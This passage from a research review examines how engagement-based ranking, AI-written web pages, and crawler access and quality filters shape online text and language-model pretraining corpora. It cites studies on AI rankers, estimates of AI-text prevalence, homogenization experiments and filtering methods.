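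These feeds gather posts by topic or community, and the study also does not show that they rank those posts by engagement. Its results are mainly relevant to norm learning, because they concern what people write after seeing a certain kind of post, regardless of the reactions their own posts get.

### Pages rewritten for an AI ranker

Website owners have adapted their pages to search engines for decades. Some now also try to get their pages into the answers of AI systems, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Language models increasingly write the pages too, which makes it possible to run the whole process of writing and ranking as an experiment.

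Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated 20 rounds of this competition. They started with real documents in six domains, from shopping to news, with 20 queries per domain and 5 to 10 documents per query. Each round had three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order.
2. A program compared the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and citations, and picked the five that best told them apart.
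3. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, rewrote about 29 percent of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to keep the facts.

The ranker stayed the same throughout. At the start and after every fifth round, a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured how similar each query's documents were to one another, and how strongly a document's closeness to the winning profile correlated with its quality score. The table shows the values at the start and after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

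| Domain | Similarity of documents | Average quality | Correlation of winning profile with quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 0.731 → 0.720 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.110 → 0.063 |
| Video games | 0.334 → 0.348 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.129 → 0.062 |
| Books | 0.406 → 0.419 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.022 → 0.004 |
| Web | 0.513 → 0.517 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.202 → 0.095 |
| News | 0.517 → 0.524 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.164 → 0.060 |
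| Debate | 0.626 → 0.628 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

Variety barely changed, and quality changed little except for a decline in Books and a rise in Retail. The correlation between a document's quality and its resemblance to top-ranked documents was weak to begin with. It fell in every domain as others copied the features of those documents, and the average dropped from 0.12 to 0.05.

In News, the correlation fell to 0.07 by round 10, rose to 0.19 by round 15 and ended at 0.06, so the size of the decline depends on when the simulation stops.

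Gao and colleagues used two controls. In the first, nobody rewrote anything, so similarity necessarily stayed the same. The second kept the rewriting but aimed it at randomly chosen features. In that control, the correlation with quality changed by +0.001 in Retail, +0.014 in Debate and −0.036 in News, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main simulation. This suggests that optimizing for the ranker, and not just repeated rewriting, weakened the correlation. The comparison is least convincing for Debate, where the control run's correlation was already close to zero at the start (0.009).

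In some domains, documents with more citations and similar features were less likely to be among the winners, once the program accounted for other features. This is only an association, and earlier experiments found that adding citations, quotations and statistics can change how visible a page is in AI answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI rankers penalize sources.

The rewriting model mostly left evidence alone. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found that 2.3 percent removed a citation and 3.4 percent added an unsupported claim. But these errors can accumulate. A document that never reaches the top is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds, so if the errors are independent, it has nearly a one-in-five chance of gaining at least one unsupported claim.

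### Programs that learn from engagement

In CHASE, the writing model received a list of features to imitate. Without such a list, language models seem to predict poorly what people respond to. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, which removes most of the advantage of answering a popular question, and divided them into four levels. They asked models from four families, including GPT and Claude, to write answers aimed at each level.

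When the target level of popularity was higher, the models' answers included more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. The researchers trained a program to predict the target level of the models' answers, then applied it to real ones. It picked the most popular of four answers about a quarter of the time, no better than chance. When the models were shown a real answer from the target level before writing, the program's accuracy rose to around 30 percent.

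A model that simply tries to write popular posts may therefore produce tidier and more heavily argued text than the posts that become popular. To write what audiences reward, it needs information about how they reacted.

Some publishers now automate this adaptation. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that wrote 26 guides to AI tools in five months, along with social media posts to promote them. A separate program scores each post by adding its reactions, three times its comments and twice its shares. It then rewrites a strategy file that the system must read before it chooses a topic or writes anything. A person approves each outline and each finished package, and can override any rule in the file.

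This is a clear case of writers adapting to engagement, because the rules are written down. One rule requires the first sentence of a post to be about the reader or the tool, never the author. It was based on the scores of 20 posts. The eight that opened with the reader averaged 341, the eight that opened with the tool averaged 317, and the four that opened with the author averaged 190.

Samples this small can't support such rules. Within the same period, the average score rose from 177 in one month to 448 in the next, and the developers could not separate the effects of topic and timing. In the first round of analysis, which covered 16 posts, contrarian openings did best, scoring 1.83 times the average. They were still the best type in the second round, but their average score had fallen by about half. The mean score across all posts fell by 33 percent between the two rounds, possibly because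 of changes in the platform's reach, tired readers or the choice of topics.

The system also keeps a list of discarded ideas that it is not allowed to try again. If a style of opening does badly a few times by chance, the system could avoid it indefinitely unless the operator steps in. A human writer can make the same mistake, but a program repeats it in every later post.

The design limits what engagement can influence. Social media posts and videos help determine topics and tone, but every factual claim must come from official documentation. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure the guides' accuracy. They report that a later version of the system produced guides for an average of $1.35 each, so the cost of writing would not stop others from running similar systems on a much larger scale.

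### Testing a change in ranking

None of these studies measures what the same people write before and after a platform changes its ranking. Brady and colleagues varied likes, Upworthy varied headlines, and CHASE varied the text while the ranker stayed fixed.

Such a study could use Facebook's change to how it ranked posts. As Nickl and colleagues recount, Upworthy's headlines flooded Facebook in 2013, when its feed favored posts that got many clicks. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, such as comments and reading time, and Upworthy lost much of its visibility. A researcher could compare outlets that relied heavily on Facebook with outlets that didn't, in the months before and after the change. If the same outlets began to write differently, that would be adaptation. If they kept their style but the clickbait sites shrank, the text on the web would change without any writer adapting.

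Researchers can measure text before and after a platform intervenes. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) examined replies before and after user-written fact-checking notes appeared, and found more outrage afterward. A new ranking rule is a broader intervention because it changes the rewards for everything people might write, rather than what they see on one post.

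A platform could test whether creators adapt to ranking by applying a different ranking rule to some of their posts for a few months. It would have to assign whole communities rather than individuals to each rule. Otherwise, creators under the old rule would see and copy the work of those under the new one, and the effect would look smaller than it is.

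## AI-written pages and the loss of variety in text

People wrote nearly all the tweets and headlines in the studies of likes and clicks, but AI systems now write a growing share of web pages. If AI systems write more alike than people do, texts could come to differ less in wording, style or ideas, even where nobody is competing for attention. The extent of this homogenization would depend on how much of the web AI writes and how similar its texts are.

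### How much of the web AI writes

Using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives going back to January 2019, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text has spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a score that is higher for domains with many links from other well-linked domains. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages on the domains with the highest scores, such as those of Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent of pages on those with the lowest, which include small businesses and personal sites. The share of pages with AI text was 29.5 percent on .com domains and about 6 percent on .gov and .edu domains.

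Edited sources contain AI text too. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9 percent of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local outlets. They also cite studies that found AI text in Wikipedia articles and in peer reviews of research papers.

The 24 percent figure covers pages that a crawler can reach without logging in and that contain at least 500 characters of text. It therefore doesn't measure the amount of AI text in individual social media posts, which face the most direct pressure from engagement-based ranking.

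### Correcting for detector errors

Nobody knows who wrote most web pages, so these estimates depend on detectors, programs that look for statistical signs of AI writing. A detector makes two kinds of mistakes. It flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. Suppose it flags a share f of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones. The true share of AI pages, p, is then

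p = (f − e)/(s − e)

If a detector flags 25 percent of pages, catches 70 percent of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 31 percent.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured false alarms by running their detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that mixed English with another language. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, and the open model had flagged neither of them. This supports treating the open model's flags on old pages as errors.

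To measure how often AI-generated text went undetected, the researchers used labeled collections in which they knew which texts were AI-generated. The open model caught about 73 percent of the fully AI-generated English texts, not counting a collection related to its training data, but only 36 percent of the non-English ones. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate error rates and the share of AI text together, for groups of pages defined by language, length, type of domain and centrality. They weighted each group by its number of pages on the web.

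Their 95 percent interval, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, is probably too narrow. The correction assumes that the detector catches about as much AI text on real pages as in the labeled collections, with some allowance for change, but more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the collections cover. The result also depends heavily on a single detector. The researchers ran a second one on English pages, but by their own model's estimate it was hardly better than chance at telling AI pages from human ones.

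Detectors can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained detectors on separate combinations of AI model, prompting method and type of text. The detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but did much worse when the prompt, the model or the subject area changed. Pangram's detectors were trained on more varied text, but they could still miss more pages written by new AI models, which would make the estimates for recent years too low.

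### Why published estimates differ

Other estimates of the AI-written share of online text range from 10 to 50 percent. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10 percent of English-language pages crawled in July 2026. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived pages and put the share at about 35 percent by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite counted only articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) and reported that about half of new ones were written mainly by AI.

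| Source | Pages counted | Languages | Corrected for | Share with AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All, August 2026 | All | False alarms and misses | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All, July 2026 | English | Neither | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | English | Neither | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived, mid-2025 | English | Neither | 35% |
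| Graphite | New articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | English | False alarms | 50% (mainly AI) |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether they count all pages or only new ones. Suppose the web has 100 old pages, all written by people, and gains 25 a year, half of them written by AI. AI pages make up 10 percent of the total after one year, 17 percent after two and 25 percent after four, while their share of new pages stays at 50 percent.

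In this example, the total grows more slowly each year. Visokay and colleagues found the opposite, even though the AI-written share of new articles in Graphite's data has been flat since early 2025. Both findings can be right if AI text is now spreading mainly through other kinds of pages, such as product descriptions, or if people are using AI to edit more of what they write.

The figure of 35 percent for pages published since ChatGPT's release is based only on pages that carried a publication date. Only 10 to 15 percent of the crawled pages had one, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, and those pages aren't a random sample.

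The difference between Pew's 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' 24 percent for all pages is harder to explain. It grows when only English pages are compared, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of those contain AI text. Both teams used Pangram's open model, but with different settings. If the model caught 73 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human text at Pew's setting, correcting for those errors would raise Pew's figure only to about 13 percent.

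Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, about 42 percent of those crawled, while Pew describes no such cutoff. Even if every AI-written page had enough text to pass the cutoff, applying it would raise Pew's corrected figure only to about 22 percent. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

Pew also ran a commercial Pangram detector on 62,370 of its pages and got similar totals, which gives some support to the lower figure. But detectors from the same company can miss the same text, so the evidence supports a range of about 10 to 33 percent for all English pages. Estimates for new pages and articles agree more closely, at a third to a half, although they cover different material.

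### Measuring how alike texts are

Self-BLEU is a common measure of shared wording in a set of texts. It calculates how many of each text's word sequences also occur in the others, then averages the results. The usual version combines sequences of one to four words. A higher score means less variety.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much two texts differ in meaning. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

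Suppose three bakers write "The loaf came out dense," "The loaf came out golden" and "My bread didn't rise." An embedding model might turn these sentences into (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), though these values are invented and real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The cosine for the first and third sentences is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the distance between them is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

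| Pair | Shared two-word sequences | Embedding distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense and golden | 3 of 4 | 0.20 |
| Dense and didn't rise | None | 0.04 |
| Golden and didn't rise | None | 0.40 |

A measure that compares words rates two texts about loaves as similar, although one baker is complaining and the other isn't. It detects no similarity between that complaint and another that uses different words. Embeddings capture the similarity between the complaints, but they can miss a loss of individual style, since two writers can make the same point in very different voices. They also combine topic, tone and opinion in one number. Jo and Raghavan (2026) note in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that embedding dimensions are hard to interpret and that there are many embedding models to choose from.

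Averages can also hide the loss of rare views. Suppose 1 percent of essays take an unusual position, and the average distance is 0.5 between two essays with the same position and 0.7 between two with opposite positions. The average across all pairs is then 0.504, and it falls only to 0.500 if every unusual essay disappears.

### Experiments on AI-assisted writing

Experiments that randomly assign access to AI tools show their effect on variety most clearly. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories access to AI-generated ideas. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories were more alike than those written without AI ideas.

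Later experiments mostly support this finding. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, cites a similar result for argumentative essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. It also cites an exception by Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found that showing people many AI-generated examples made the group's ideas more varied. This may be because examples widen the range of a group's ideas when people build on them, but narrow it when people adopt them in place of their own.

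People in such experiments often have little reason to improve on the first suggestion, so Jo and Raghavan offered bonuses. They asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a pitch for a digital camera. A random half of each group worked with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Within each half, some people could earn a bonus for technical quality and others for originality compared with their peers.

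The chatbot's complete drafts were very similar to one another; for example, stories opened with "I woke up." Most people with access to the chatbot asked for at least one complete draft (91 percent of story writers and 83 percent of pitch writers), but they rarely accepted it unchanged, and their revisions restored much of the variety. On most embedding measures, their finished texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

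Among people with the chatbot, those offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than those offered a bonus for quality. The difference in stories was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. People with the originality bonus kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. In the story task, they spent up to 50 percent more time on their prompts without a matching gain in variety, so their own edits probably mattered more than their prompts. The technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower.

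No more than a quarter of participants, those with the most original texts, could earn the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. Competition may therefore explain part of the effect. People who knew the AI tools better relied more on their suggestions and wrote more similar texts.

In an experiment by Su and colleagues, 398 people wrote essays about the four-day workweek, most of them with access to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For one group, the chatbot wouldn't write text until a person's own draft stated a position and argued for it. People in this group spent more time writing and sent more prompts than those with an ordinary chatbot.

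The chatbot's complete drafts were very similar to one another in Jo and Raghavan's experiments, so a site that publishes such drafts unedited probably adds much less variety than one whose writers revise them. The 24 percent estimate for the web counts unedited and revised pages together, so it can't show how much variety the web has lost.

### Similarity across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that different AI models often converge on the same answers, so having many models write the web may not keep it varied. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, each with many possible good answers. In one example, 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times. Most of the answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

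This similarity matters because experiments with a single chatbot might otherwise exaggerate the loss of variety. If different chatbots give people similar suggestions, competition between AI companies won't by itself restore much variety. But a writer can still ask for something unusual, and a short request for a metaphor gives a model little to work with.

AI text also tends to use a narrower vocabulary. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies. Almost all of those that measured the variety of words found less of it in AI text than in human text, though two found more. The evidence is somewhat dated, since more than half of the studies used GPT-3.5. It is also mostly about English, and only nine studies tried more than one type of prompt.

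News provides a counterexample to this loss of variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) examines articles that GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models wrote by imitating one or more other articles. The imitation could make coverage more varied in meaning, but it also left out information about sources. Greater embedding distance between articles therefore does not always benefit readers, because losing or distorting details can also increase it.

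### Variety and tone across the web

Dolezal and colleagues checked whether such effects show up outside experiments by comparing 33 monthly samples of new English-language pages from the Internet Archive, dated August 2022 to May 2025. They estimated how much AI text each sample contained and tested whether other features changed with it.

Web pages were more similar in meaning during months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). AI pages were also more similar to one another than human pages were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.070 against 0.053. Both averages are close to zero because random web pages have little in common. The comparison doesn't adjust for subject, so the AI pages could be more alike partly because more of them advertise similar products.

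Tone changed more clearly. AI pages averaged a positivity score of 0.70, about twice the 0.34 of human pages, and months with more AI text had more positive pages (a correlation of 0.56). Dolezal and colleagues link this to language models' tendency to flatter and be overly optimistic.

The researchers found no significant link between AI text and factual errors, the number of outgoing links or the similarity of writing styles. But 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed leaned toward agreeing that distinct styles are giving way to a uniform voice.

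The style result is weak evidence that styles remain varied. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and the correlation for style was 0.24. The paper also describes its style measure in two ways, once as a comparison of style embeddings and once as the overlap of three-letter sequences. The second measure would miss many of the habits that make a text sound like AI.

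Some of those habits are spreading. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as frequent between early 2023 and early 2026 in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remained rare. Words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry," more than doubled, but most of that rise came before 2024. Writers or developers may since have learned to avoid the best-known signs of AI, so counting these words could understate the amount of AI text.

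### Ranking and AI tools as separate causes

Ranking and AI tools can both make texts more alike, but timing and experiments partly separate their effects. The shift in news headlines that Nickl and colleagues describe began around 2000, long before chatbots, so AI tools can't have started it. Ranking can't explain the results of the experiments on AI-assisted writing, because texts became more alike there without any platform ranking them.

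Tone can also help distinguish the two causes, since they seem to push it in opposite directions. Negative words raised the click rates of Upworthy's headlines, and Twitter's engagement-based feed showed angrier posts, while AI pages are unusually positive. If a site's writing becomes both more uniform and more cheerful, AI is the more likely cause. But the two effects can cancel out, leaving the average tone of the web unchanged even as both kinds of text become more common.

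The available data on the web since 2022 can't show how much each cause contributes. Commercial pages depend more on visitors than government pages do, but they also contain far more AI text, so comparing the two would mix both effects. The Bluesky study doesn't separate the effects either, because its feeds may not have ranked posts by engagement.

The two causes can also act together. They did in CHASE, but variety barely changed, perhaps because the model had to keep the facts of the documents it rewrote. That constraint would not apply if a publisher asked a model for a new article each time, so variety might fall more.

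Jo and Raghavan found that people copied less from the chatbot when originality was rewarded, which suggests that the effect of AI tools also depends on what people gain from their writing. Engagement-based ranking doesn't reward originality itself, but it could favor an unusual post if readers are tired of the usual ones. It could therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of AI on variety, depending on how audiences respond to familiar text.

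## What crawlers and quality filters let through

Ranking and AI tools both change what people publish, but a page affects a model only if a crawler can copy it and the developer's filters keep it. Most pages don't meet both conditions. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, and about 3.15 billion of them, or one in 80, contributed to the pretraining mix. When developers discard this much, their filters can affect the training data more than the makeup of the web does.

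### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a crawler copies 1,000 pages, of which 200 are hook-driven. One filter keeps 30 percent of the hook-driven pages and 10 percent of the rest. The corpus then has 60 hook-driven pages out of 140, or 43 percent. A different filter, applied to the same 1,000 pages, keeps 3 percent of the hook-driven pages and 12 percent of the rest. That corpus has 6 hook-driven pages out of 102, or 6 percent.

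The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of hook-driven pages for each other page:

Odds in the corpus = odds on the web × (share of hook-driven pages kept ÷ share of other pages kept)

The odds on the web are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The first filter multiplies them by 3 and the second by 0.25.

These rates are invented. Developers who document their filters usually report what they remove by stage, topic or language, which doesn't show what share of hook-driven pages gets through. The best available evidence is what each step selects for.

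### Which pages a crawler can reach

Crawlers that respect access controls can't copy posts behind a login. For public pages, website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. A crawler can ignore the file, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

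*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind three AI training corpora and found a sharp rise in restrictions. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens in these corpora that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost zero to more than 5 percent, and to more than a quarter among the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the tokens in C4, one of the three corpora, and often contradicted the site's own robots.txt.

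A newer survey, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that only about 1.3 percent opted out of AI training. National rates ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31 percent opted out.

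These national rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3 percent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9 percent of those on the Common Crawl list.

Many opt-outs from AI training are a platform's default rather than the site owner's choice. The online-shop platform Shoptet sets "no AI training" as the default for its customers, and this setting accounts for 78 percent of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70 percent on the Slovak one. When owners had to opt out themselves, at most 2.1 percent did.

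Large sites supply a lot of material, so restrictions by a few of them can affect a disproportionate share of a corpus. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined 11.6 million samples from the 50 largest base domains in a collection of images with text. About 47 percent came from sites that completely barred OpenAI's training crawler, and 27 percent from sites that completely barred Common Crawl's.

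The sites that remain open may also be less reliable. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, in which 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. If a corpus drew equally on both kinds and lost every site that blocked any AI crawler, the share from misinformation sites would rise from 50 to 69 percent. The real effect is smaller, since many of these sites block only some crawlers and older archives may still hold their pages.

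It is unclear how these closures affect the share of hook-driven text. Popular sites include both careful newspapers and clickbait publishers, and the surveys don't separate the two. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, so blocking them can make a site harder to find. This gives sites that depend on visitors a reason to allow these crawlers.

### Posts that platforms supply directly

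A platform can close its pages to crawlers and still supply posts to AI developers, as Reddit does through its licences with Google and OpenAI. Google said in February 2024 that its agreement would give it structured access to newer posts and "enhanced signals" to help it display and train on Reddit content. Google didn't say whether these signals included votes. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would get real-time, structured content through Reddit's data interface.

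Companies that own both a platform and a model don't need a licence from another company. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its AI on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, as it already did elsewhere, but not on private messages with friends and family. X's terms of service have explicitly allowed the use of posts to train AI models since November 2024, and the company says in its help pages that it may use public posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

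The companies don't say in any of these statements whether they select posts by likes, views or replies. A company with access to those counts could use them to favor popular posts or to leave out posts that mainly provoked arguments.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl can't copy every page it knows about. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that the crawler decides mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links:

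H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all other sites. If two sites link directly to a bakery's site and four others are two links away, the bakery's score is 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4.

Links come from people who run websites, so they measure a different kind of attention from clicks and likes. They are a poor guide to what later filters will keep. Ostendorff simulated a crawl with room for a tenth of the available pages and scored the results with several quality classifiers, programs that estimate how useful a page is for training. Choosing sites by link centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random. Ostendorff also estimates that one real crawl by Common Crawl left out 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it already had. A disproportionate share of these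 pages belong to news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that the uncopied pages on a site resemble the copied ones.

Little of what Common Crawl copies is likely to have gone viral. Visokay and colleagues report that in August 2026, about 70 percent of pages with enough text to analyze came from the least-linked domains, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

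### Cleaning and deduplication

Developers first have to separate a page's text from its menus, buttons and code. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) compared ways to process Common Crawl by training identical models on the results. Models trained on text from two specialized extraction programs averaged 24.1 and 24.5 across 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A model trained on the text that Common Crawl extracts itself averaged 20.7.

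Simple rules and the removal of duplicates then eliminate most of the pages, as the figures for Olmo 3 show:

| Stage | Documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Common Crawl documents at the start | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mix | 3.15 billion |

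The rules remove non-English pages, pages from blocked spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A well-written hook violates none of these rules, so a long enough post that begins "I threw out my starter after learning this" would pass as easily as a plain explanation of dense bread.

Filtering rules can also discard useful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science web pages Reflection had selected for its Beam model. Reflection therefore separates these pages early and gives each subject its own rules.

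Removing duplicates limits one effect of popularity. Without it, a viral story that 50 sites copy word for word might appear in the corpus 50 times. The Olmo 3 developers note that text with more copies tends to be slightly better, but they remove the copies anyway and later repeat pages that a classifier scores highly. Removing duplicates doesn't help if 50 sites retell the story in their own words, which AI tools now make easy.

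### Votes as a sign of quality

Some of the best-known filters have relied on engagement. When OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2, an early language model, it found much of Common Crawl unintelligible. As a cheap way to find better pages, it collected those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls this a sign that other users found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny." The resulting corpus, WebText, drew on 45 million links. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that it held just over 8 million documents after cleaning.

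A threshold of 3 karma is low, so it mainly excludes links that almost nobody liked. It doesn't favor a post with 10,000 votes over one with 10. But a page still had to appear on Reddit and get some approval there to enter the corpus.

OpenAI then used WebText to filter a much larger part of the web. For GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and the page entered the corpus with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of being included, and one with 0.5 had less than 3 percent. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on an expanded version of WebText, which supplied 22 percent of the training mix although it made up less than 4 percent of the available tokens.

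Other developers copied the method. *The Pile* (2021), an openly released corpus, trained its Common Crawl filter on a recreation of WebText. It used an exponent of −3 instead of −9, which let more low-scoring pages through, and kept 24 percent of pages.

DCLM trained its classifier on high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and on OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers mostly written by GPT-4. It kept the tenth of pages that most resembled these texts. A model trained on those pages scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when the classifier was trained on Wikipedia and 34.7 when it was trained on a recreation of WebText. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of ELI5 from that of OpenHermes.

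Both designs train a classifier to distinguish the selected texts from random web pages. The training data includes no low-scoring Reddit posts, so the classifier mostly can't learn what makes one post more popular than another. It learns what sets the whole collection apart, such as patient explanations in plain English. DCLM's filter may therefore favor the explanation of dense bread over the hook, even though votes helped choose its examples.

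Filtering by votes can also remove angry content. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier Allen Institute corpus, left out Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because low-scoring content is more likely to lead to emotionally charged arguments. The same rule could favor angry content on other sites, since the meta-analysis led by Brady found that posts with moral and emotional language spread further on social networks.

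### Scoring educational value

FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released in 2024, selects pages by their estimated usefulness for teaching rather than by votes. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, a smaller and cheaper model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers keep pages that score at least 3. Developers have since reused the method in other languages. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a version that started with ratings of 100,000 pages.

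The instructions to the rating model can also lower the scores of commercial text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish project, gave gambling and adult pages a fixed score of 0 and kept advertising, property listings and pages written for search engines below 3.

Educational value is closer than votes to what people might endorse on reflection, but it's much narrower. A good short story or a moving personal essay may score poorly because it teaches little in this sense. A useful lesson may score well even with a clickbait title.

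In DCLM's tests, its own filter, which learned partly from Reddit votes, also produced better models than FineWeb-Edu. With 280 billion training tokens each, a model trained on DCLM's pages scored 50.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3 percent. Developers who choose filters by test scores would have picked DCLM's.

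### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Votes still influence some recent corpora. The Olmo 3 classifier was trained on ELI5, OpenHermes and two collections of chatbot conversations. *GneissWeb* (2025), a corpus from IBM, combined DCLM's classifier with a second one trained partly on pages an AI model had rated highly educational.

Other developers now use AI models to rate pages. *Gaperon* (2025), an English and French project, used a classifier that rates pages as low, medium or high quality on criteria that include grammar and suitability for the audience. It kept only the high-rated pages from one English collection, which reduced the collection from 4.7 trillion tokens to 1.9 trillion.

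For Beam, released in November 2026, Reflection had a language model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained a classifier on the labels. It then tested several classifiers on a small set of difficult pages that people had selected and labeled. The measure was the chance that a good page gets a higher score than a bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Beam's own 0.91. When Reflection used each classifier to set how often pages were repeated in training, reaching the same result on general web text took about 1.35 times as much computing power with DCLM's classifier as with Beam's.

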